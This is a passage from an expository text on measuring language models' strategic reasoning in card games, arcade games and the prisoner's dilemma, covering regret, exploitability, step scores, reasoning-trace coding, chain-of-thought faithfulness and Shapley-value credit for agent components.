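GPT-6 Astra had zero regret in 99.1% of its decisions and stayed above 98% at every level of difficulty. This is much better than the poker results for older models would suggest, although these games are far smaller than Texas hold'em.

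Zero regret can be easy to achieve when many actions are equally good. At about 29,000 of the 66,306 decisions, at least one action that the calculated equilibrium never uses was also optimal. The share of perfect decisions also doesn't show how bad the others were. A player who makes one terrible move in a hundred could lose more than a player who often makes tiny mistakes, so average regret is worth reporting too.

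The greater problem is that the method only works on games small enough to solve exactly. The figures for the hardest third rest on only two of its 16 games, because the other 14 are too large to solve on one machine. Those 14 also separate the models most, and for them the researchers had to go back to comparing chips won. A wargame with thousands of possible actions is far too large to solve exactly.

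### The cost of being predictable

Another limitation of regret against an equilibrium opponent is that it can be zero for a strategy that is easy to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium policy is to choose at random. A player who always plays rock has zero regret against this policy, but loses every round to an opponent who always plays paper.

No score for single moves could reveal this mistake, because there is nothing wrong with any one choice of rock. The mistake is in how often the player chooses it. Let a win be worth one point and a loss cost one. If a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, an opponent who knows them can win, on average, the largest of *r* − *s* (by playing paper), *s* − *p* (by playing rock) and *p* − *r* (by playing scissors). This is the policy's exploitability:

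| Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average regret against equilibrium | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Low exploitability doesn't guarantee a win against a particular opponent either. Zhuang and colleagues use the last two policies in the table to explain how GPT-4 could beat their Llama model. The player who mixes rock and scissors is closer to equilibrium than the one who always plays rock, but when they meet, the first player draws half the rounds and loses the rest.

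To test whether models randomise, Shadarevian and colleagues took the decisions where the equilibrium policy mixes several actions and gave each one to the models ten times. The strongest models nearly always chose the most likely action under the equilibrium policy, and GPT-6 Astra changed its answer on only 9% of these decisions.

The researchers conclude that no model mixes its answers in the equilibrium proportions, but GPT-5.4 may be an exception. After a correction for chance, about 7% of its answers would have had to change to match those proportions, and the 95% interval includes zero. The figure was 19% for GPT-6 Astra and 39% for Llama 3.3. The results for some Google models are weak evidence about randomness, because the researchers called them with a fixed random seed, which made their ten answers repeat.

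This predictability gave opponents surprisingly little to exploit. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated that an opponent who knew how a model plays at these decisions and responded perfectly would gain about 0.02 chips per deal against GPT-6 Astra, 0.06 against the top models on average and 0.13 against the weakest. The three weakest models lost much more through ordinary mistakes, losing 0.88 chips per deal to an equilibrium policy that isn't designed to exploit them.

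These small gains may not carry over to other games or longer matches. The calculation assumes that the model plays its equilibrium policy at every other decision, so it leaves out whatever an opponent could win from mistakes there. The loss also depends on the game, and in rock-paper-scissors it can be far larger.

A model that randomises correctly can still lose chips. One of GENSTRAT's games has three cards, and its rules reveal who holds the Queen. A player who bets against the Queen must therefore have the Jack or the King. At equilibrium, this player bets every King and bluffs with 9 out of 13 Jacks, which leaves the player with the Queen indifferent between calling and folding. GPT-6 Astra worked this out and bluffed with the Jack. Llama 3.3 always called with the Queen, so Astra lost six chips on each bluff.

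Astra's bluff has zero regret against the equilibrium policy but is a serious mistake against Llama's actual policy. Astra didn't know whom it was playing and had no memory of earlier deals, so the lost chips show that it lacked a model of this opponent, not that it plans badly.

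## Scoring the reasoning steps during play

A model that answers questions about a position correctly may still ignore its own answers when it plays. One way to check is to ask the questions during the game, as Lin, Roberts and colleagues (2025) did in *GAMEBoT* for eight games. At each turn, the model answers two or three questions about the position and then chooses its move. It gives each answer in a fixed format, and a program computes the correct answer and compares the two.

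### Three questions in Surround

Surround is an arcade game similar to Snake. Two players steer lines that grow across a grid of 20 by 40 cells, and whoever runs into a wall or a line loses. Before each move, the model has to:

1. read the contents of the four cells next to its position;
2. list the moves that lead to an empty cell;
3. say whether each of these moves is safe, meaning that it leads to at least ten connected empty cells.

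The prompt shows the model how to answer the third question. The model starts from the cell it would move into, adds the empty cells next to it, then the empty cells next to those, and stops when it reaches ten cells or runs out. In the prompt's example, moving right leads into a pocket of only four cells, so the move is unsafe.

This method measures the size of the open space, which isn't quite the same as how long a player can survive in it. In the pocket of four cells, two are dead ends that branch off the same cell, so a player could visit only three before crashing. A program can mark the answer exactly, but the size of the space only approximates what matters for winning.

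Lin and colleagues score the first two questions by accuracy, the share of correct answers. They score the third by the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the model's positive answers that are right and *R* is the share of true cases that it finds. They use F1 where one answer is much more common than the other, because a model could then get high accuracy by always giving the common answer.

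The *step score* for a game is the average over its *n* questions:

*I* = (*I*₁ + … + *I*ₙ)/*n*

The *outcome score* is

*O* = Σ*R*ⱼ / Σ*T*ⱼ

where *R*ⱼ is the reward from match *j* and *T*ⱼ is the highest possible reward. In most of the games, a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so a model with nine wins, three draws and eight losses has an outcome score of 0.05. In poker and negotiation, both *R*ⱼ and *T*ⱼ come from the game's own system of rewards.

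These are the results of six models in Surround:

| Model | Adjacent cells | Available moves | Safe moves | Outcome score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.04 | −0.34 |

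The better models could identify what was next to them but not which moves would trap them. A win rate alone wouldn't reveal this pattern. These models still beat weaker ones, perhaps because avoiding an immediate crash was enough. GPT-4o lost all 20 of its matches against a program trained to play Surround by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards).

The limit on reply length, as well as poor planning, may have contributed to the low scores for safe moves. The method requires a model to write out many cells for each possible move, and Lin and colleagues limited each reply to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words). The published step scores for Surround don't follow the formula. They match the result of averaging the scores for the first two questions, then averaging that result with the score for the third. This gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while the formula would give it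 0.73.

### Step scores and results

Lin and colleagues tested 17 models from 2023 and 2024. Each pair played 20 matches of every game, with each model going first in half of them. Every model also played a program that chose its moves at random, for a total of 340 matches per model in each game.

GPT-4o had the highest average step score (0.52) and the highest average outcome score (0.42). Lin and colleagues say that step scores are highly predictive of results, but they don't give a correlation. Calculated from their published averages, it is 0.92 across the 17 models. The same calculation for each game separately gives:

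| Game | Questions before each move | Correlation with results |
|---|---|---|
| Surround | Adjacent cells, available moves, safe moves | 0.91 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Winning moves for the model, winning moves for the opponent | 0.89 |
| Negotiation | Value to the model of the opponent's offer and of its own offer | 0.80 |
| Checkers | Moves that create a king, moves that lose a piece for nothing | 0.77 |
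| Pong | Direction of the ball, where it will arrive | 0.75 |
| Othello | Whether a corner is available, moves between two enemy pieces on the edge | 0.74 |
| Connect Four | Winning moves for the model, winning moves for the opponent | 0.73 |
| Texas hold'em | Chance of winning with the two private cards, rank of the best hand | 0.32 |

The correlation is high in tic-tac-toe because the correct answers to the questions nearly determine the move. A player who sees every winning move for both sides only has to take its own or block the other's. In hold'em, the questions cover only the model's own cards, and even the chance of winning comes from a list in the prompt. They leave out what the opponent might hold and what the model could infer from its bets. With 17 models, the 95% confidence interval for the hold'em correlation runs from about −0.19 to 0.69, so the true value could be zero or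 fairly high.

None of the 17 questions across the eight games is about the opponent's strategy. Lin and colleagues list opponent modelling among the abilities that negotiation tests, but the scored questions only require the model to add up what an offer is worth to itself. The model is also prompted to work out which items the opponent values most, but that answer isn't scored. Although a program can compute winning moves from the rules, it can't compute what another language model intends. GAMEBoT is therefore mainly a test of situational awareness during play.

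The high overall correlation also doesn't show that getting the steps right causes a model to win. The weakest models were bad at nearly everything, including making legal moves in checkers, and that alone would produce a strong correlation. A better test would check whether a given model plays worse moves right after a wrong answer.

### When the two scores disagree

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest step score in Pong, 0.97, but an outcome score of only 0.12, compared with GPT-4o's 0.45. Lin and colleagues reviewed the recordings and found that Claude predicted the ball's position accurately but kept trying to centre its paddle there, although the prompt had suggested hitting the ball near the paddle's edge. The game skips frames, so the paddle sometimes couldn't stop at exactly the right place and moved back and forth around it until the ball went past.

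Llama 3.1 70B did badly at hold'em for a different reason. When it misread its hand, for example by taking two pair for a full house, it tended to bet aggressively and lose all its chips. The step score counts each misreading as one wrong answer, whether the model loses two chips or a hundred as a result. Llama's step score of 0.47 was above average for the 17 models, but its outcome score was −0.23.

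GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged their chances in hold'em well but often folded too early. They sometimes folded when they could have checked and stayed in the hand for free, even though the prompt told them to consider checking first. Lin and colleagues suggest that the models may not fully understand the rules. Asking the models what they would lose by folding at that moment could test this explanation.

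### Coaching the player

The main objection to this method is that the model learns how to play from the questions. A model that wouldn't have looked for its opponent's winning moves on its own has to look for them when prompted. Its score then measures how well it follows a given procedure, not whether it would have come up with one itself.

Lin and colleagues' own experiment supports this objection. They had five models play against themselves, with the full GAMEBoT prompt on one side and a simpler prompt on the other. One simpler prompt asked only for a move, and the other added a general instruction to think step by step. The table adds up the results of all five models, for 100 matches in each cell:

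| Simpler prompt | Tic-tac-toe (wins, draws, losses for the full prompt) | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| Move only | 69, 14, 17 | 63, 0, 37 |
| "Think step by step" | 54, 22, 24 | 58, 0, 42 |

The full prompt clearly helped in tic-tac-toe. In Connect Four, its 58% win rate against the step-by-step prompt could be luck, since the 95% interval includes 50%. The benefit also varied between models. In tic-tac-toe against the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o won 14 matches and lost 5 with the full prompt, while Claude 3 Sonnet won 7 and lost 6. Coaching through the prompt could therefore change how the models rank as well as how well they play.

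This experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the questions, because the full prompts also contain strategy advice that Lin and colleagues took from tutorials by human players. The tic-tac-toe prompt explains where to start and how to respond when the opponent starts in the centre or a corner. That advice might have been enough to win some matches without any questions.

Lin and colleagues intended the prompts to work as tutorials, to test whether a model can learn from the information it receives instead of relying on its training. This is a reasonable goal, and it makes the comparison fairer to models whose training data included little about Othello. But predicting how a model will negotiate without a tutorial requires a different test.

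They loosened the prompts for newer *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They removed the strict order of steps because they had found that too much structure could hold these models back. But a model with more freedom may not report its steps in a form that a program can check.

In a follow-up with five newer models at Connect Four, for example, DeepSeek-R1 beat Gemini 2.0 Pro by seven matches to three and drew 8–8 with o1-preview. But its F1 score on the questions was 0.18, compared with 0.40 for Gemini and 0.85 for o1-preview. Lin and colleagues found that R1's reasoning was hesitant and repeatedly revised, and that it often failed to state its intermediate results as instructed. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that it couldn't identify the winning moves.

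Researchers could measure the effect of coaching by having each model play both with and without the questions before each move. When the model plays without them, researchers could ask the same questions after each move in a copy of the conversation. The difference in results would show how much the questions help, and the answers in the copy would show what the model could work out when it hadn't been coached on its move.

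### Coding free reasoning

The alternative is to let the model reason without prescribed steps and then classify what it wrote. This avoids coaching the model, but someone has to decide what counts as each kind of reasoning.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran into this problem in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory* (2025), which used the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In their version, both players earn 3 points per round if they cooperate and 1 if they both betray. If only one betrays, that player earns 5 and the other gets nothing. Each match has a fixed chance of ending after every round, set at 10%, 25% or 75% depending on the tournament. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against each other and against simple programs, such as *tit for tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The models wrote a short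 explanation before each of their 31,949 moves.

A Gemini Flash model and Claude 3 Haiku then classified a random tenth of the explanations by whether each one mentioned how long the match might last and whether it offered a hypothesis about the opponent's type. Gemini found such a hypothesis in 73.0% of the explanations in the sample and Claude in 85.5%.

The two coders agreed in 86.6% of cases, but they would often have agreed by chance because both usually answered yes. At these rates, random answers would match 66.3% of the time (0.730 × 0.855 for yes, plus 0.270 × 0.145 for no). *Cohen's kappa* measures how far the agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could:

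κ = (0.866 − 0.663)/(1 − 0.663) = 0.60

Payne and Alloui-Cros describe this as moderate agreement. Kappa was higher, at 0.75, for mentions of match length. In describing their method, they give a single figure of 0.79, which is higher than both.

In nearly all the disagreements, Claude coded yes and Gemini coded no. The two totals differ by 12.5 percentage points and the coders disagreed on only 13.4% of cases, so Claude must have coded yes and Gemini no in about 13% of cases, and the reverse in less than 0.5%. Payne and Alloui-Cros looked at a sample of these cases and found that Gemini coded yes only when the reasoning stated an explicit hypothesis, for example that the opponent seemed to be playing tit for tat. Claude coded yes for any reasoning that depended on the opponent's moves, such as cooperating because the opponent had just cooperated.

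Claude's threshold is too low for a test of opponent modelling, because tit for tat reacts to every move without modelling its opponent. Gemini's reading is closer to the question the researchers asked, although it could miss a player who predicts the next move well without naming the opponent's type. A written definition with borderline examples would probably have reduced the disagreement.

How often a model mentions its opponent is also a poor guide to how well it plays. Where the coders agreed, they found opponent modelling in 75.3% of the OpenAI models' explanations and 76.6% of the Gemini models'. Yet when matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, GPT-4o mini cooperated 96% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 2%. Cooperating mostly gave points away when another round was so unlikely, and GPT-4o mini was eliminated from the tournament.

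### Matching the reasoning to the game

Shadarevian and colleagues asked a more useful question, which is whether a kind of reasoning goes with better results in the games that call for it. They had Gemini 3 Flash score 9,778 reasoning traces from GENSTRAT's generated card games on three rubrics, and compared the scores with properties of the games that they had measured by simulation:

| Kind of reasoning | Matching property of the game | Extra margin per rubric point in the top third of games |
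|---|---|---|
| Private information | How much a player loses by ignoring its own cards when it plans | 1.15 chips |
| Planning depth | How much the best action depends on unseen cards and later play | 0.93 chips |
| Opponent modelling | How much the best action depends on who the opponent is | No clear benefit |

The models did roughly the same amount of reasoning about private information and later moves whether it mattered a lot or a little in the game. Only opponent modelling increased in games where it mattered more, and only slightly. But models that did reason about private information or plan ahead in games where this mattered a lot tended to win more chips in those games.

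These results are correlations, so a stronger model may plan further ahead in its trace but win more chips for other reasons, such as better arithmetic. The rubrics also reward the amount of reasoning, whereas GAMEBoT checks whether the answers are right. A long and completely mistaken analysis of the opponent could get a high score under the rubrics. The findings do hold across different judges.

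The games may explain why opponent modelling didn't help. The models played a single deal against an unnamed opponent, so they had little evidence about how it played. There was also little to gain from modelling the opponent. In simulations, Shadarevian and colleagues compared the best action against a particular opponent with the best action against opponents in general. In every game, the average difference was at most 5% of the typical spread of results. These simulated opponents used simple policies, so modelling a more skilful opponent might help more.

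### Does the stated reasoning drive the move?

Both methods assume that what a model writes is related to what it does. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind GAMEBoT, found that a model's actions in poker often don't follow from its own reasoning. They call this a "knowing-doing gap". The free folds in GAMEBoT's hold'em matches may be another example.

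Payne and Alloui-Cros give another example. GPT-4o mini correctly stated that the match had a 75% chance of ending, then cooperated to build trust for later rounds that would probably never come. The coders would rightly record that it had considered the length of the match, even though it missed the obvious conclusion that building trust was unlikely to help.

Researchers could measure this gap directly from GAMEBoT's records. If a model lists a winning move in tic-tac-toe and then plays somewhere else, its action contradicts its answer, even if the answer was wrong. Lin, Roberts and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

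A trace can also match the move without having caused it. A model might choose a move for reasons it never mentions and then write a plausible justification. Researchers call a trace *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that their models' explanations were faithful, partly because the explanations varied systematically with the moves. For example, when the opponent had just betrayed it, OpenAI's model retaliated 76% of the time if its explanation contained opponent modelling and never if it didn't. But the same pattern could appear even if the explanations had no influence on the moves, because a model that had already decided to retaliate would naturally mention the betrayal when it justified its move.

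The better evidence comes from a mistake. When the match had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini almost always betrayed. In the coded sample, only one explanation mentioned the length of the match and still led to cooperation, and it contained an error. Gemini had calculated an expected length of four rounds, which would be right for a 25% chance of ending, instead of 1.33. Cooperating made sense given the mistake, which suggests that the calculation influenced the move. But this is one case, and a model already inclined to cooperate might have been more likely to overestimate the length.

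Research outside games suggests that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both and justified each one. The rate of these contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o mini and about 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two models that played most of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments. Neither study tested moves in a game, and newer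 models may behave differently.

Changing the reasoning and seeing whether the move changes is a stronger test than looking for correlations. Shadarevian and colleagues did a simple version of this by running four models with a low and a high thinking budget, on the same deals and against the same opponents. All four won more chips with the high budget, between 0.06 and 0.53 more per game, but only the largest gain, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, was statistically significant. More thinking therefore helped at least one model, but the experiment can't show which part of the reasoning made the difference.

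Editing the trace could show whether a model's stated reasoning affects its move. For example, a model holding the Queen in Kuhn poker might write that its opponent bluffs with half of its Jacks, and then call a bet. A researcher could change the estimate to "never bluffs" and let the model continue from there. If the model now folds, its estimate of the opponent influences the move. If it still calls, the estimate may have had no effect on the move, or the model may have disregarded the edited claim because it didn't fit the rest of its reasoning.

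## Supplying the correct answer for one component

A quiz can show that a model misjudges its opponent, but not whether the mistake makes it lose any games. To find out, researchers can tell the model the truth about the opponent, leave the rest of the task to it, and measure how much its play improves. They can do the same with the state of the game.

In Kuhn poker, suppose player one bets every King and half of its Jacks, and a model playing second always folds the Queen to a bet. Each fold costs it a third of a chip on average, compared with calling. The model may not know how often this opponent bluffs, or it may know and still not see that it should call. What the experimenter tells the model determines which steps are left for it to do:

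| Information supplied | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|
| The opponent bets every King and half of its Jacks | Work out the chance of a Jack, work out the value of calling, compare it with folding |
| The chance that the bettor has a Jack is one third | Work out the value of calling, compare it with folding |
| Calling loses 2/3 of a chip on average and folding loses 1 | Compare the two |

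If the model starts calling once it is given the opponent's bluffing rate, it lacked only that fact. If it calls only after it is given the chance that the opponent has a Jack, it also has trouble working out that chance from the bluffing rate.

Researchers can't supply the correct policy in this way, because that would reveal the correct move. But they can have a program choose the best move given the model's own beliefs. If the model estimates that the opponent bets one Jack in five, the chance that the opponent holds a Jack is 1/6 and the program folds, so the wrong estimate is enough to explain the model's mistake. If the model correctly estimates that the opponent bets half of its Jacks, the program calls, so a model that folds anyway made its mistake after forming its belief. This test assumes that the model acts on the estimate it states, which it may not do.

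The prediction questions in WGSR-Bench include the opponent's preferences, but the model only predicts a move, so the questions don't test how it would play with that information. The same team's wargame agent couldn't be used to test this either, because the team had not yet connected its modules for situation, opponent and policy.

### Two components, four conditions

Suppose that an invented agent plays the same wargame with and without each kind of help, and wins this share of its games:

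| | No opponent model supplied | Correct opponent model supplied |
|---|---|---|
| **No state supplied** | 40% | 42% |
| **Correct state supplied** | 45% | 70% |

Supplying both the state and the opponent model adds 30 percentage points, while the state alone adds 5 and the opponent model alone adds 2. Someone who tried each kind of help alone would therefore conclude that neither matters much. The *interaction* is the part of the joint gain that the separate gains don't account for, which here is 30 − 5 − 2 = 23 points.

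The credit for each component depends on the order in which the agent receives them. If the state comes first, it adds 5 points and the opponent model then adds 25. If the opponent model comes first, it adds 2 points and the state then adds 28. The *Shapley value* is a component's average contribution over all possible orders. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Here it is (5 + 28)/2 = 16.5 points for the state and (2 + 25)/2 = 13.5 for the opponent model, which add up to the full 30.

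These credits don't show how the two abilities interact. An agent that won 40% of its games with no help, 56.5% with the state, 53.5% with the opponent model and 70% with both would have the same Shapley values but no interaction. Improving either ability alone would clearly help that agent, while the original agent would need improvement in both. All four win rates are therefore worth publishing alongside the credits.

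The independent-steps model, under which two agents with different faults both succeeded 51.3% of the time, would fit the original agent badly. If success were the product of three separate chances, supplying the state would remove the first chance from the product. The agent would then read the state correctly 89% of the time (40/45), read the opponent correctly 95% of the time (40/42), and form a good policy only 47% of the time. The predicted win rate with both kinds of help would also be 47%, far below the actual 70%. A developer who relied on this calculation would work only on planning and neglect the other two abilities.

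One possible reason for the error is that the agent's misunderstandings come together. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that each game turns on one decision. The agent wins 70% of the time if it has both the state and the opponent right at that point, and never wins otherwise. The following shares would then produce all four win rates:

| At the decisive moment, the agent has | Share of games |
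|---|---|
| Both right | 57% |
| Only the opponent right | 7% |
| Only the state right | 3% |
| Both wrong | 33% |

In a third of the games, correcting one mistake leaves the other in place, so giving only one kind of help achieves little. A quiz at the decisive moment would have revealed the problem, because the agent would score only 60% on questions about the state and 64% on questions about the opponent. Quizzing the agent and supplying correct answers therefore work best together.

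Interactions are also hard to measure, because they combine the errors of four estimates. The 95% interval for the 23-point interaction would run from about 4 to 42 points with 100 games in each condition, and from about 17 to 29 with 1,000.

### Dividing credit among more components

For *n* components, the Shapley value of component *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

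where the sum covers every set *S* of the other components, |*S*| is the number of components in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the agent's performance when it has exactly that set. The factor in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the components in *S* come before *i*. The number of conditions doubles with each component, so three components require eight and five require 32.

*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) uses this method on the parts of an AI agent, though not to supply correct answers. It divides the agent into planning, reasoning, action and reflection, starts with a default version of each, and replaces them with versions from the model under test in all 16 combinations. A part's credit therefore depends on how good the default was. A model could get a low score for planning because the default already planned well.

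Adding a component can also make an agent worse. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of tool use, reasoning, reflection, memory and planning on question-answering tasks. On 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, an agent with all five components answered 24% correctly, compared with 43% for the best combination of three. The 43% is probably slightly too high, since it is the highest of many noisy results, but the two 95% intervals (16% to 32% and 33% to 53%) don't overlap. Planning had a negative Shapley value on GSM8K and on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. On HotpotQA it lowered the score by an average of 2.9 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 5.5). These tasks have no opponent, so planning may be more useful in games.

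### Telling a model its opponent's strategy

Shadarevian and colleagues ran the opponent half of the experiment in GENSTRAT's generated card games. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B each wrote programs that play both seats of 20 games. Because a program follows fixed rules, the researchers could state the opponent's strategy exactly, which they couldn't do for a language model.

In the *disclosed* condition, the player's instructions contained the opponent's program and a plain-language description of it. In the *hidden* condition, the player received neither. Three models played the same deals under both conditions. Disclosure raised their average margin by 0.72 chips per game (95% interval 0.19 to 1.30). Since the margin counts both the player's gain and the opponent's loss, the player won about 0.36 more chips per deal.

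For five games that they could solve, the researchers also calculated the best and worst possible responses to each program. A player's *efficiency* is its position between the two:

(*V* − *W*)/(*B* − *W*)

where *V* is the player's result, *W* is the value of the worst response and *B* is the value of the best. If the worst response loses four chips and the best wins two, a player who wins one chip has an efficiency of 5/6, or 0.83. An efficiency of 0.5 is only the midpoint of this range and doesn't represent average or neutral play. Luck can push a measured score slightly above 1.

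| Model | Extra margin with disclosure | Efficiency, hidden | Efficiency, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.87 (0.27 to 1.53) | 0.81 (0.70 to 0.90) | 1.02 (0.82 to 1.28) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 (−0.23 to 2.08) | 0.71 (0.53 to 0.84) | 1.01 (0.80 to 1.25) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.45 (−0.55 to 1.53) | 0.53 (0.24 to 0.79) | 0.53 (0.37 to 0.72) |

GPT-5.4 and Claude came close to the best response once they were told the opponent's strategy. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, which played only the disclosed condition, reached 0.98 and 0.97. Gemma was only a middling player in the main tournament, so its score suggests that responding to a known strategy in these five games doesn't take one of the strongest models.

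The lower scores in the hidden condition show how much knowing the opponent's program helped GPT-5.4 and Claude, not that they are bad at inferring strategies. Each match was a single deal, so they saw at most a few of the opponent's moves, and even a perfect reasoner couldn't have reconstructed the program from those. To test inference, researchers could let a model play many deals against the same hidden program and record how quickly its results approach those of the disclosed condition. Shadarevian and colleagues didn't test repeated play.

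Llama's unchanged efficiency suggests the opposite problem, that it can't use a strategy even when it knows it. The evidence for this is weak, because Llama's true gain could be as large as GPT-5.4's. If the two conditions are treated as independent, the 95% interval for Llama's change in efficiency is about −0.33 to 0.33, and the interval for GPT-5.4's gain of 0.21 is about −0.04 to 0.46. The true intervals may be narrower, because the models played identical deals in both conditions. Llama's margin across all 20 games rose, but not significantly.

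A broader comparison also found no sign that stronger models benefit more from disclosure. Each extra chip of tournament strength was associated with 1.10 extra chips against disclosed programs and 0.92 against hidden ones. The difference of 0.18 has an interval from −0.40 to 0.75.

Disclosing the opponent's strategy may also have helped the models to understand the state. In the three-card game where Llama kept calling GPT-6 Astra's bluffs with the Queen, DeepSeek V3.1 also called every time, and its reasoning treated the bettor as equally likely to hold the Jack or the King. But the bettors in the tournament almost always had the King, so GPT-5.4 did better by folding. Telling DeepSeek how rarely its opponents bluff would improve both its opponent model and its estimate of the hidden card. In games with hidden cards, researchers therefore can't attribute the whole gain from supplying the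 opponent's strategy to better opponent modelling.

### Switching perception and memory on and off

Other researchers have supplied the state of the game. Hu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *lmgame-Bench*, tested 13 models on six video games, including Tetris and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The benchmark, which appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, has three modules:

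- *Perception* replaces the picture of the game with text. In the four games played on a grid, the text comes directly from the game's software and lists each object's position, such as a box at (2, 3), so it is always correct.
- *Memory* gives the model a record of recent positions and moves, along with written reflections on what went well or badly.
- *Reasoning* allows the model to think at length before it moves.

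Hu, Huo and colleagues compared ten models with and without support for both perception and memory. The average score rose with support in all six games, significantly in five. But four of those five had *p*-values between 0.014 and 0.049, and only the gain in Candy Crush, a game about matching sweets, would remain significant after a strict correction for six tests. Most averages come from three runs, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

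Separate results for each module show how differently the two can combine. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments*, a companion paper from an overlapping group, tested six models under all four conditions in four games. OpenAI's o4-mini scored as follows:

| Game | Neither | Board as text | Memory | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
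| Sokoban | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 0 |
| 2048 | 97.6 | 117.0 | 115.1 | 120.6 | −13.9 |
| Tetris | 15.0 | 38.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 | −12.4 |
| Candy Crush | 110.7 | 32.0 | 202.3 | 487.3 | 363.7 |

In Sokoban, the whole improvement came from the text description, which suggests that o4-mini could plan better than its original score indicated but had trouble reading the picture. In 2048, a puzzle about merging numbered tiles, either module alone gave most of the benefit, and adding the other gave little more.

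The Candy Crush scores resemble the invented example but are more extreme. The text description alone lowered o4-mini's score well below the 116.5 that random moves earn, yet it added 285 points when the model also had a memory. The Shapley method attributes 273 points to memory and 103 to the text. Perhaps o4-mini kept repeating ineffective moves until the memory module flagged them. However, one of the four averages has a standard deviation of 198 over three runs, and a rough 95% interval for the interaction extends from slightly below zero to more than 700. The interactions in 2048 and Tetris could easily be noise.

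Zhang, Yu and colleagues conclude that the two modules together generally help most, with additive or even multiplicative gains, but adding memory to the text description lowered o4-mini's average in Tetris from 38.0 to 25.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in Sokoban from 6.0 to 4.3. The largest gain in their Tetris results is a mistake. The table lists GPT-4o's score with both modules as 106.7, which is its score in 2048, while the paper's main results give 14.0.

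GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick scored zero in Sokoban under every condition, even when given a correct description of the board, so reading the picture can't have been their only problem. They may still have made smaller improvements that didn't raise their scores, such as pushing a box closer to its target.

The same three models account for more than four fifths of the average gain in the game 2048, and most of their gain came from memory. Memory raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from 44.6 to 98.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 57.8 to 102.5 and GPT-4o's from 70.4 to 107.0. Random moves score 100.4, so memory mostly stopped these models from playing worse than chance. Zhang, Yu and colleagues attribute the poor play to weaker models repeating invalid moves, a simpler fault than failing to plan far ahead.

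The memory module in lmgame-Bench supplies reflections as well as memories. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models tested, writes these reflections for every player. The sample reflections in the paper comment on the last move and then suggest what to do next. A weak model that improves with this module may therefore be following o3's strategy.

Neither set of experiments covers the full two-by-two design for strategic reasoning. The puzzles have no opponent to model, and GENSTRAT's players received the visible state as text in both conditions.

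### Side effects of the supplied information

Extra text can change how a model plays for reasons unrelated to the information it contains. It makes the prompt longer, and it draws attention to something the model might otherwise have ignored. For example, a description of the opponent's strategy also reminds the model to think about the opponent. Researchers can check for these effects by giving the model a text of similar length that contains nothing new, such as a restatement of the rules.

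The wording of a prompt can also affect scores. Hu, Huo and colleagues had two graduate students each write a prompt for 2048, and o4-mini averaged 4,432 points with one and 3,680 with the other. (These scores use a different scale from the table above.) The difference may be luck, since each prompt had only three runs and the standard deviations were about 1,000. Refining both prompts with a program reduced the difference to 469 points. An experimenter who supplies information in only one wording can't tell how much of the effect comes from the information and how much from the wording.

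The supplied information may also exceed what any player could know. Against the Kuhn poker opponent who bets every King and half of its Jacks, a perfect player with the Queen calls a bet and loses 2/3 of a chip on average. If someone reveals the hidden card, the player calls against a Jack, folds against a King and breaks even. This gain of 2/3 of a chip doesn't indicate a weakness, because the player was already perfect. It would be fairer to supply only the best conclusion that the available evidence supports, which here is a one-third chance of a Jack. A perfect player who already knew the opponent's habits would gain nothing from that, so any improvement would reflect something the model had failed to work out.

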